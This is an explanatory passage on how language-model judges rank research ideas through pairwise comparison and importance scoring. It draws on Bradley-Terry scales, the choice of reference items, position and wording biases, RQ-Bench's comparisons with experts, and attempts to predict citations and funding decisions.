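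### Turning wins into a scale

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns wins and losses into a scale. It gives each item a strength, s, and relates the strengths to the chance of winning:

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

Only the gap between the two strengths matters. The gap equals ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds that i wins.

Suppose idea A beats a reference idea in 75% of trials. Its odds of winning are 3 to 1, so its strength is ln 3, or about 1.10, above the reference. Idea B beats the same reference in 60% of trials, so its odds are 1.5 to 1 and its strength is about 0.41 above the reference. The gap between A and B is 0.69, so the model predicts, without a direct comparison, that A would beat B at odds of 2 to 1, or 67% of the time. For 100 proposals, one round against a single reference takes 100 comparisons, while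 comparing every pair once takes 4,950.

Elo ratings, used in chess, express win rates as point leads, so a 75% win rate equals a lead of about 191 points. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used such ratings to rank systems that generate research ideas, based on more than 6,000 comparisons by 105 computer scientists. One system led the language model it was built on by 177 points, equivalent to a win rate of about 73%.

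The meaning of a win rate depends on what counts as a trial. If the trials are repeated runs of one judge on the same two ideas, a 75% win rate measures how often the judge changes its verdict. A perfectly consistent judge would prefer A every time, so the formula would give A an infinite lead even if A were only slightly more novel. Measuring the size of the difference requires trials that vary in some other way, such as across several judges or reference ideas.

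The scale also has no fixed zero. Adding 2 to every strength changes none of the predictions, so we can't tell from the strengths alone whether any of the ideas is novel. Chen and colleagues let their experts choose a winner, a tie or "Both Bad", but they count "Both Bad" as a draw in their main ranking. Two excellent ideas and two poor ones can therefore produce the same result. To interpret A's lead of 1.10, we must already know how novel the reference idea is.

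### Choosing the reference item

A reference that nearly always wins or nearly always loses reveals little about the other items. Suppose A and B are still 0.69 apart but are compared with a much stronger reference. A wins 3.8% of its trials and B wins 2.0%. With 50 trials for each idea, the results would be roughly as follows:

| Reference | A's expected wins | B's expected wins | Chance that A finishes ahead |
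|---|---|---|---|
| Close to A and B | 37.5 | 30 | 93% |
| Much stronger | 1.9 | 1.0 | 60% |

In general, the information from one trial is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that a given side wins. This is 0.25 when the two sides are evenly matched, 0.19 when one side wins 75% of the time and 0.02 when it wins 98% of the time.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how the choice of reference affects rankings of chatbots. They used each of 22 models in turn as the reference, with 750 prompts and five judges, and compared the rankings with one based on judgments of every pair of models. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau was 0.96 when the reference was Gemma 3 27B, a middling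 model, but 0.82 when it was o3, the strongest. The weakest models also made poor references.

When o3 was the reference, it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts provided no information about how the others ranked. Even with the most informative reference, two models got different verdicts on only 61% of prompts on average, compared with 45% with o3. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a small advantage, a 55% win rate, takes 617 prompts on which the two models get different verdicts. With o3 as the reference, that means about 1,372 prompts in total, and the benchmark has only 750.

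The choice of reference affected agreement with human rankings at least as much as the choice of judge. Depending on the judge, the best and worst references differed by 0.18 to 0.31 in correlation with the human ranking of the models, while the best and worst judges differed by 0.18. But a good reference mostly helps to reproduce the judge's own preferences with fewer comparisons. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average correlation was 0.90 with the judge's full ranking but only 0.48 with the human ranking. Comparing every pair raised the correlation with the human ranking to just 0.50.

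Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding the strongest and weakest candidates as references, testing the reference on a small sample first, and comparing every pair when there are only two or three items. They add that a reference is middling only relative to a particular group. For example, a funder that compared student proposals with a prize-winning paper would learn mainly that the paper is better than all of them. Similarly, a shortlist needs a stronger reference than the full set of applications did.

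### Position effects, cycles and contradictions

Pairwise judges have several well-documented faults, and the best known is that the order of presentation can change the verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models as judges on 650 questions with six answers each. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy set, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard set. The table shows how often swapping the order of a pair led to conflicting verdicts.

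| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People (50 questions) | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Different people judged the two orders, so the human figures also include ordinary disagreement between them. Sternlicht and colleagues found that pairwise verdicts on novelty also depend on the prompt. They report that accuracy fell when they asked a judge only once in each order instead of three times.

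Feng and colleagues suspect that judges change their criteria from pair to pair. When they had a judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair, conflicts between its verdicts in the two orders fell by 16.1%.

Shifting criteria can also produce cycles. A judge might prefer idea A to B for its method, B to C for its data, and C to A for its application. No set of strengths can represent this, because A would have to be stronger than B, B than C, and C than A. If each idea wins its favourable comparison 75% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same strength and predicts 50% for every pair.

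Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found such contradictions in 15.2% of groups of five chatbot answers when Llama 3.1 70B was the judge, and in 24.3% when GPT-4o was. Most were conflicts over ties rather than true cycles. The judge tied A with B and B with C, but not A with C. This can be reasonable if two differences too small to notice add up to a noticeable one.

A model can also give an item a lower score than another but prefer it in a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues found that the two methods conflicted in 23.3% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o. These figures include pairs that tied under only one of the methods, so reversals were less common. In Feng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 Chat's scores and comparisons agreed on 77.7% of easy pairs but only 41.5% of hard ones.

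Wang and colleagues reduced both kinds of contradiction by averaging the possible scores on a 100-point scale, weighted by the judge's probability for each, and by combining the probabilities of each verdict across the two orders. For Llama 3.1 70B, conflicts between scores and comparisons fell from 23.3% to 14.9%, and groups of five with a contradiction fell from 15.2% to 4.4%. Accuracy improved only slightly, with the share of comparisons that matched human-checked labels rising from 80.4% to 81.6%.

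### How much these faults harm a ranking

A judge that often contradicts itself may still produce a good ranking. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that most contradictions involve items of nearly equal quality, where mistakes do little harm. In the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of that comparison by the gap in strength between the two items. If the gap is zero, both outcomes are equally likely and a reversal leaves the log-likelihood unchanged. If one item should win 95% of the time, the gap is ln 19, or 2.94, and a reversal is strong evidence that the judge made an error.

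Brocai and Becker first simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs but made their errors in different places. The rankings were much worse when the errors fell mainly on pairs that were far apart. A judge's overall agreement rate therefore doesn't determine how good its ranking will be.

They then had six small models rank 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand and 200 student essays by quality. For the school texts, the table shows how often three of the models kept the same verdict when the order changed, and how well their rankings matched people's.

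| Judge | All pairs | Closest quarter | Furthest quarter | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |

Gemma changed its verdict on most pairs, always in favour of the first text, but ranked the texts about as well as GPT-5.4 nano did. Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, ranking accuracy correlated at 0.90 with consistency on the furthest pairs, 0.56 with consistency on all pairs and 0.25 with consistency on the closest pairs. Only the 0.90 correlation was statistically significant, and all three rest on only 12 results from six judges. True cycles were rare, rounding to 0.0% for every judge.

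Rankings based on human comparisons can be stable for the same reason. Chen and colleagues' experts agreed about novelty in only 54.4% of the comparisons that more than one of them judged. Yet rankings of systems recalculated from random halves of the experts had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking. But each system took part in hundreds of comparisons, while a single research proposal may get only a few.

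Brocai and Becker's argument is also less reassuring for a funder, who cares most about close calls near the cut-off. Nobody has shown that people judge novelty the way they judge the readability of school texts, and they may disagree even about ideas that a ranking places far apart.

### Preferences for irrelevant features

Repeating a comparison doesn't remove a preference for an irrelevant feature, and comparing items instead of scoring them can make that preference stronger. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four open models as judges. Both answers in a pair followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, but one had been rewritten to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. When the models scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85 to 93% of cases. When they compared the answers directly, they declared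 a tie in only 2 to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties and told them to consider only the formatting.

Tripathi and colleagues then took ordinary chatbot answers that a judge had rejected and rewrote them in the same ways. The judge preferred the rewritten answer in about 35% of comparisons, but when it scored the answers separately, its scores reversed in only about 9% of cases. These pairs had no established correct verdict, so some rewritten answers may have been better. The scores may also look robust partly because a coarse scale hides weak preferences. Still, the results raise a concern for judgements of novelty, because authors can describe the same idea more or less assertively.

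UniSRM, a model that judges recorded speech, is a clearer case. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports that adding a second of silence to each end of a clip hardly changed UniSRM's scores. In direct comparisons, however, its preference for the padded clip fell to 0.069, where 0.5 is neutral. Other judges reacted differently to silence, but the paper still concludes that comparison makes judges in general more sensitive to small differences, whether or not they matter.

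This sensitivity explains why comparison helped GPT-5 separate tied answers and why a win may mean little. Yagubyan's two judges named winners when they compared competing answers, even though the average scores they gave those answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten, and neither difference was statistically significant.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* cites evidence that text written to fool the judge can inflate an item's result more easily when the judge scores items separately than when it compares them.

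### RQ-Bench

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) introduces RQ-Bench, the most demanding test of side-by-side novelty judgement. It uses research questions instead of full ideas, because judging a full idea also means judging its method and feasibility. The researchers started with highly cited computer science papers from January 2025 to April 2026. For each paper, language models identified the earlier work that influenced it, the gaps it addressed in that work, and its contributions. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote the questions that the paper answered. This produced 1,434 questions from 746 papers. People checked 50 of the questions and agreed that the source paper addressed each one.

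Six models read the same earlier work and each proposed five questions. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then rated the questions from 0 to 3 for originality, how well they addressed a gap, and non-obviousness. For non-obviousness, a 0 means the next experiment any reader would propose, and a 3 means an unexpected angle not hinted at in the earlier work.

The judges scored each question either separately or in a single list containing the authors' question and one model's five questions. The single-list condition is side-by-side scoring, not strict pairwise comparison. The model won if its highest-scoring question scored above the authors' question. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5 on non-obviousness.

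| Judge | Separate: model / tie / authors | Side by side: model / tie / authors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.5% / 48.4% / 7.1% | 79.3% / 12.4% / 8.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% / 49.1% / 7.6% | 53.3% / 39.2% / 7.5% |
| Combined | 27.2% / 59.1% / 13.7% | 49.1% / 36.8% / 14.1% |

The combined row counts a win for the model only if both judges prefer its question, and a win for the authors if either judge prefers theirs. Side-by-side scoring turned many ties into wins for GPT-5.5 and left the authors' share almost unchanged. Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that comparison amplifies the judges' preference for generated questions.

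The best-of-five design may also explain the increase. If all six questions were equally good and a judge ranked them at random without ties, one of the model's five would come first five times in six (83%). Breaking ties therefore helps the model even if the judge is unbiased. The increase also depended on the judge. With DeepSeek as the judge, side-by-side scoring lowered win rates for addressing gaps for all six models and for originality for five of them.

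### Where experts disagreed with the judges

Comparing the judges with human experts gives better evidence of bias. In 50 cases, two experts compared the authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's five questions, without knowing which was which. They used the same definition of non-obviousness as the judges.

| Evaluator | Preferred authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
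| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

One case started from the paper on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The authors' question was how to use its kind of tree search in training language models to reason. GPT-5.5's question was what changes AlphaZero would need to learn shogi under a particular rule about kings entering enemy territory. Both experts found the authors' question less obvious, but both judges chose the shogi question.

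The two experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, and the two judges did in 52%. Agreement between experts and judges was lower. Gemini agreed with one expert in 22% of cases and with the other in 40%, while the rates for DeepSeek were 28% and 34%. These rates need a correction for chance because the evaluators favoured different sides so strongly. Kappa, which makes this correction, is about 0.21 between the experts, 0.09 between the judges, and 0.03 to 0.06 between an expert and a judge when calculated from the published percentages. The judges' verdicts on individual cases were therefore almost unrelated to the experts', and the very low raw agreement came mostly from their opposite overall preferences.

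The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to the earlier papers. A simple measure of textual similarity didn't detect this. By that measure, the authors' questions were closer to the earlier papers than GPT-5.5's were. Sinhahajari and colleagues therefore asked the judges directly how much each question depended on a particular paper's method, data or results. Gemini rated the authors' question as less dependent in 82% of the same 50 cases, and DeepSeek did so in 90%.

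These verdicts on narrowness matched the experts' verdicts on non-obviousness more often than the judges' own verdicts on non-obviousness had. Agreement with the first expert rose to 72% for Gemini and 76% for DeepSeek, and agreement with the second rose to 46% and 50%. However, a judge that always chose the authors' question would have agreed with the first expert in 78% of cases and with the second in 56%. Asking about narrowness reversed the judges' overall preference, but there is no sign that it helped them identify when an expert preferred GPT-5.5's question.

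Part of the narrowness came from the instructions. The question-generation prompt told the models not to introduce themes from outside the papers they had read, a restriction the human authors did not have. When Sinhahajari and colleagues removed the constraining instructions, Gemini's questions became as broad as the authors' on the judges' measure. But Gemini, acting as judge, scored the broader questions lower on both non-obviousness (1.46, down from 1.81) and originality (1.90, down from 2.39). This suggests that the judge's scores had favored narrow questions.

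In a new sample of 50, the experts still preferred the authors' questions, by 62% to 24% and 56% to 36%. The judges were less one-sided than before. Gemini favoured the generated questions by 50% to 22%, but DeepSeek was almost evenly split (40% to 38%). Experts and judges agreed 30 to 40% of the time on non-obviousness, and 42 to 50% when the judges decided on narrowness instead, so asking about narrowness helped less this time.

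Two experts and 50 cases are weak evidence for a general claim. In the first sample, the second expert preferred the authors' question 28 times and GPT-5.5's 19 times. A difference that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the expert had no preference. The experts may also have recognised some of the authors' questions, which came from highly cited papers in the experts' fields. If the judges' scores were used to choose GPT-5.5's best question, the judges would tend to favour it again because they had already overrated it. That would exaggerate the judges' preference, but it wouldn't explain why the experts preferred the authors' question.

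### Which biases a comparison removes

A reference item can make verdicts more decisive without making them less biased. The Bradley-Terry model shows which biases disappear and which remain. Suppose a judge adds a bonus, b, to an item's strength for something other than novelty:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[(s_i + b_i) − (s_j + b_j)]))

Comparing two items removes general leniency, because a bonus that raises every score by the same amount cancels out. A bonus that only one item gets remains in full. Suppose two questions are equally novel, but the judge adds 1.10 to the one that follows more closely from a gap in an earlier paper. The judge will pick that question 75% of the time, and neither running more trials nor adding a second judge with the same preference will correct this.

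This would explain why judges may do better when both items come from language models. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge compared pairs of research reports written by automated systems. It agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. Chen and colleagues' collection also contains only generated ideas. The best of 14 judges agreed with experts on overall quality 72.56% of the time, with ties counted as half, but most judges were below 70%. Neither result is directly comparable with RQ-Bench, because overall quality is a broader criterion than non-obviousness and the first study used only ten pairs.

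A reference should therefore match the items in origin, format and level of detail as well as in strength. A published paper's question is a poor reference for generated questions if the judge favours one kind over the other. RQ-Bench could test for this bias by having experts and judges compare GPT-5.5's questions with those of another model. If the bias depends on the kind of question, experts and judges should agree more often on these pairs than they did when one question came from a published paper.

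## Whether importance can be given a reference point

Earlier work can settle whether a method is new. If a 2019 paper describes the same method, it wasn't new in 2024. Importance can't be settled this way, because it depends on a purpose and a community, and often on later events.

A result's importance can depend heavily on which community is judging it. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found an efficient way to test whether a number is prime that never errs and needs no unproved assumption. Complexity theorists, who study which problems computers can solve efficiently, had looked for such a method for decades. People who write encryption software hardly needed it, since they already had faster tests with a negligible risk of error. A theorist could rate the result's importance 5 out of 5 and a software engineer could rate it 2, without either being wrong.

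Later events can change an item's importance but not its novelty. The difficulty of splitting large numbers into their prime factors had little practical use until 1977, when the inventors of RSA encryption built their system on it.

### A scale with two described ends

An early and influential importance scale had almost no reference points. *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to run 25 characters in a simulated town. Each character stored its experiences as short notes, and the model scored every note's importance from 1 to 10. The prompt described only the two ends of the scale, with 1 for something mundane, such as brushing teeth, and 10 for something extremely poignant, such as a break-up or a college acceptance. The system added this score to scores for recency and relevance to decide which memories a character would recall.

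The prompt didn't define a 4 or a 7. The two ends of the scale also implied a viewpoint, because they measured emotional weight. Leaving the stove on matters a great deal to anyone who wants the house to be safe, but it isn't poignant. A rough sorting was probably enough for believable characters. In their experiments, Park and colleagues switched off larger parts of the system, such as planning, and didn't test the importance scores separately.

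Current research systems still use similar scales. *IdeaScientist* (2026) includes a prompt for scoring a proposal's impact from 1 to 10, based on how significant the contribution to the field would be if the idea works and whether it addresses a problem that matters. The words "if it works" usefully separate importance from feasibility, and the prompt also contains an example. But the second question does not specify to whom the problem must matter.

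### Four possible anchors

Researchers have tried to anchor importance to several kinds of evidence, and each leaves something out.

| Anchor | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Use by later researchers | Use outside research, and whether a citation is praise or criticism |
| Expert recommendations | The opinion of people who read the work | Good work that no expert happened to read |
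| Funding decisions | What a panel chose to support | Importance apart from feasibility, budget and the applicant's record |
| Outcomes after someone carries out the idea | Whether it worked | Ideas that nobody tried, and the skill and luck of those who did |

### Predicting citations, prizes and other impact

In *SCIIMPACT*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on seven measures of impact: citations, awards, references in patents, media attention, stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and downloads of datasets and of AI models. They collected 215,928 pairs from 19 fields. In a citation pair, both papers came out in the same year and one had at least twice as many citations as the other. For the first four measures, the model saw only titles and abstracts and had to pick the paper with more impact. Guessing would be right half the time.

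| Model | Citations | Awards | Patents | Media | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 68.8% | 77.2% | 60.4% | 62.7% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.0% | 68.0% | 54.9% | 58.7% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on past outcomes | 69.9% | 83.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 68.5% |

Unaided judgement was better than chance but often wrong, even though these pairs left out close calls. Training on labelled outcomes let a small model match or beat o4-mini on most measures. The labels give the model a kind of reference point because they show what its developers count as impact. The largest models available in 2026 might make better unaided judgements, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test them.

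Awards were the easiest to predict, particularly Nobel Prizes. Each Nobel pair compared a prize-winning paper with another by the same scientist, and the trained models chose correctly 89.8% of the time. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have memorized information about these famous papers. They argue that memorization can't be the main explanation overall because training helped so much, but training could also teach a model to use information it had already memorized. A better argument is that accuracy in predicting citations was about the same for papers from 2001 to 2005 as for those from 2016 to 2020, although the older papers had had more time to become famous.

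A model can also try to predict how many citations a paper will receive. Cao, Flicke and colleagues (2026) attempted this harder task in *LLM4Impact*, using two million papers. Their system combines a language model with outside data available at publication, including the paper's authors, venue and references, and how many citations those references already had. It then adjusts the prediction for the paper's field and date. The table gives the typical error over the first five years. The published errors are logarithmic, so the table converts them into the factor by which the predicted count plus one missed the true count plus one.

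| Predictor | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, unaided | 7.8 times too high or low |
| Qwen3.5 4B, unaided | 5.2 times |
| SciBERT, a text model trained on past citation counts | 2.3 times |
| LLM4Impact without the field and date adjustment | 2.2 times |
| LLM4Impact without the citation network | 2.1 times |
| LLM4Impact | 2.0 times |

Most of the improvement came with training on earlier papers' citation counts. The citation network and the adjustment for field and date each added a little. The adjustment works like the mappings that convert a judge's scores into human scores.

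The larger unaided model's estimates of citation counts were further off than the smaller one's, but it was slightly better at identifying which papers would be cited in their first few months (0.68 against 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing). It was therefore better at ranking papers than at estimating their counts, as defenders of unaided ratings would expect.

Even an accurate citation forecast may not be a judgement of importance. Cao and colleagues changed one detail at a time in 20 computer science papers and found that changing the venue had the largest effect on predicted citations. Taking venue into account may make the forecast more accurate, because a prominent venue brings readers, but the research is the same wherever it appears.

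### How memory can pass for judgement

In *LLM-Metrics*, Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026) propose measuring a paper's impact by how well language models remember it, without asking them to judge it. They reason that people discuss high-impact papers more, so these papers appear more often in training data and models remember them better. They gave 17 open models multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. The models' combined memory scores had a rank correlation of 0.15 with the papers' citation counts in May 2026.

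The models might have read the papers' citation counts during training, so Shen and colleagues looked separately at the 2024 papers, most of which had at most two citations when training ended. The correlation was 0.19 for these papers and 0.06 for the 2023 papers. The models are therefore unlikely to have produced the 2024 result by copying citation counts. The difference between the years doesn't show that memory works better for recent papers, because with only 134 papers from 2024 and 415 from 2023, a gap that large would arise by chance nearly a fifth of the time.

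Publication year may also have inflated the overall correlation. Three-quarters of the papers date from 2023, yet the overall correlation is much closer to the 2024 figure. Older papers have had more time to collect citations and to enter training data, so memory and citations would correlate across the whole set even if they were unrelated among papers of the same age.

The signal is weak, but a similar one could contaminate any test that asks a model to rate published work. Suppose the attention a paper received correlates at 0.5 with how familiar the paper is to a model and at 0.6 with its later citations. If familiarity and citations are related only through attention, a model that rates importance by familiarity alone will produce ratings that correlate at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 with citations. This would look like modest skill, even though the model hasn't assessed the work. The model could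 even give good reasons for its ratings, because its training data included discussions of why the papers mattered. A new proposal has no such history, so the apparent skill would disappear when a funder used the model to rate proposals.

Familiarity also favours well-known authors. Of the four kinds of question, those about authors best separated highly cited papers from the rest, and Shen and colleagues connect this with the extra attention that prominent authors receive. In Zyskind's check, models didn't match reviewers' opinions of an idea's novelty any better when they recognised the idea. Memory can help more with importance, because a paper's reception is close to what the models are asked to judge.

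### Matching experts' opinions

*Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models against recommendations from H1 Connect, a service where biomedical researchers recommend articles. In the first task, models had to separate articles with at least three recommendations from articles in the same journal issues that had none. Given only titles and abstracts, GPT-5 was right 68.5% of the time and the other models 54 to 66%. Six rated examples raised GPT-5's accuracy to as much as 71.9%. Training on thousands of labelled articles raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 64.6% to 84.0%.

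The second task used articles that a single expert had recommended and rated good, very good or exceptional. Guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-5 was right 38.8% of the time without examples, and the trained GPT-4o mini only 46.3%. One expert's choice between neighbouring levels is an unreliable standard, so no judge could be expected to score very highly. Still, the models detected large differences in reputation much better than small ones.

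Expert opinion and citations also differed on the small differences. In the second task, GPT-5's ratings matched citation indicators more closely than the experts' ratings did. Whether GPT-5 or an expert was the better judge of importance therefore depends on whether expert opinion or citations are the reference point. Examples on similar subjects often made models agree more with the experts but didn't consistently bring them closer to the citation indicators.

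A clearly stated purpose seems to make the task easier for models. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. A criticism counted as significant if addressing it would meaningfully improve the paper. The scientists rated significance from 0 to 2, and only for criticisms they considered correct.

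| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Mean significance |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes, but their correct criticisms were more significant on average. Part of this advantage may come from the instructions, which limited them to five criticisms per paper. Human reviewers had no limit and made about nine on average, which left more room for minor points. Even with a narrow purpose and a written definition, two scientists assessing the same criticism agreed on its significance only 59.9% of the time (kappa 0.31).

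### Matching funding decisions

Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, compared model scores with reviewers' scores for 142 applications to the Swedish Medical Research Council in 1994. Their prompt repeatedly mentioned the year so that models wouldn't mark the proposals down as outdated. The models' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with the reviewers' scores, and the best model, Gemma 3 27B, reached 0.33. That is 56% of the correlation between reviewers, which was therefore about 0.59, so disagreement among the reviewers can't explain most of the shortfall. However, the form asked for a score for the applicant's competence, and the models didn't have the applicants' personal details.

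Matching these reviewers perfectly would not have been desirable. An earlier study by Wennerås and Wold found that women applying for the same fellowships had to be substantially more productive than men to receive similar scores. A judge model anchored to those decisions would also learn the preference for men.

Models and panels can also weigh novelty differently. Kousha and Thelwall describe a study by Machado (2026) of 139 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund, in which ChatGPT-4o compared pairs of proposals and chose which should be funded. People were more likely to fund proposals that human reviewers had rated as more novel, but ChatGPT-4o was no more likely to choose them. The model may have failed to detect the novelty, or detected it without giving it weight in funding choices. The sample is small, and the result doesn't show which proposals would have led to more important work.

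Human panels don't give novelty a fixed weight either. Kolarz and Machado (2025), in *Inside the Funding Process*, found in reviewers' reports for an Austrian funding programme that novelty had higher priority in the first stage of selection and scientific quality in the second. In a medical grant experiment, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, evaluators gave novel proposals lower scores, perhaps because they expected such projects to fail more often. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, compared this penalty with the effect of an evaluator's own expertise, which lowered a proposal by about 30 places in a ranking of 150, according to Times Higher Education's *Highly novel research proposals ‘being systematically rejected’*. A judge model that matched the Austrian panel would therefore disagree with the medical evaluators about how much novelty should count.

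Winning a grant and producing influential work are different outcomes. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* describes a study of proposals from two large US universities between 2021 and 2025. Proposals written with more AI were about four percentage points more likely to win funding from the National Institutes of Health, and were associated with about 5% more publications. But those publications rarely became highly cited, and the proposals stayed closer to previously funded work. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that the study found no significant link between AI use and funding from the National Science Foundation. These are all associations, and the researchers who used AI may have differed in other ways.

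### Ratings before and after the work

If an idea's importance depends on what happens when someone carries it out, a description of the idea gives only part of the evidence. Two studies led by Chenglei Si, a computer scientist at Stanford, show how much a rating can change. In the first, which The Decoder covered in *AI-generated research ideas are more novel but there is a catch*, experts completed nearly 300 evaluations and rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas.

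In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested such ideas in practice by assigning them at random to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours on one idea and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing whether the ideas came from a person or a model. Scores for novelty, excitement, expected effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

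Excitement is the measure closest to importance, and the fall in excitement scores suggests that even experts find importance hard to judge from a description. Novelty scores fell too, although the experiments couldn't have changed the earlier literature, so the reviewers may have imagined more in the short descriptions than the finished projects contained. With only 43 projects, the size of the difference is uncertain. The later scores are also opinions, and an unexciting first paper can lead to something important.

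To test importance ratings cleanly, researchers would record the scores before the outcome exists. They would first state a purpose, a measure and a deadline, such as how many hospitals use a method within five years. They would choose ideas newer than the judge's knowledge cutoff. They would also keep the scores secret, because a high score could attract the money and attention that make an idea succeed. Ideas that nobody carries out have no outcome to measure, so the researchers would also need to have some low-scoring ideas carried out, preferably chosen at random.

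The wait can't be very short, because about nine in ten of the papers in Cao and colleagues' main test set had no citations in their first few months. One shortcut is to test an older model on papers published just after its training cutoff, since their early reception is already known. This avoids the wait, but people may no longer use that model.

### A fact to get right or a viewpoint to match

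Some of these results suggest that importance is partly a matter of fact. A claim about importance that names a community, a purpose and a date is a forecast that can prove wrong. Different measures of impact also seem to have something in common. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on one measure at a time, its average accuracy was 63.2%. Training on all seven together raised it to 68.5%, though the larger amount of training data may account for some of that gain.

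The opposing view is that the choice of purpose does most of the work, and that no outcome can show which purpose is right. Suppose two proposals have known effects, on a ten-point scale:

| Proposal | Effect on scholarship | Effect on medical practice |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 7 |

If scholarship has weight w and practice has weight 1 − w, A's importance is 8w + 2(1 − w) and B's is 4w + 7(1 − w). A scores higher when w is above 5/9 (about 0.56). A research council that gives scholarship 60% of the weight will prefer A, and a health charity that gives it 50% will prefer B. They agree on every fact, so a better forecast can't resolve their disagreement.

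The weight given to each criterion can also change. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) warns that the perceived value of originality, feasibility and impact can shift with context, so a system tuned to one period's ratings may later lose its apparent gains. Sikimić (2025), in *Fair or Flawed?*, argues that experts must keep updating both the knowledge and the values used in research evaluation, and that reviewers should be free to override a model's suggestions.

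Someone who believes there is a fact of the matter about importance can reply that most disagreements aren't only about how to weigh the effects. The council and the charity will seldom know the effects in advance, so part of their dispute will be about what the proposals are likely to achieve. A judge model could help with that part by forecasting each effect separately. The funder would still have to set the weights, and asking the model only for "importance from 1 to 10" leaves that choice to the model.
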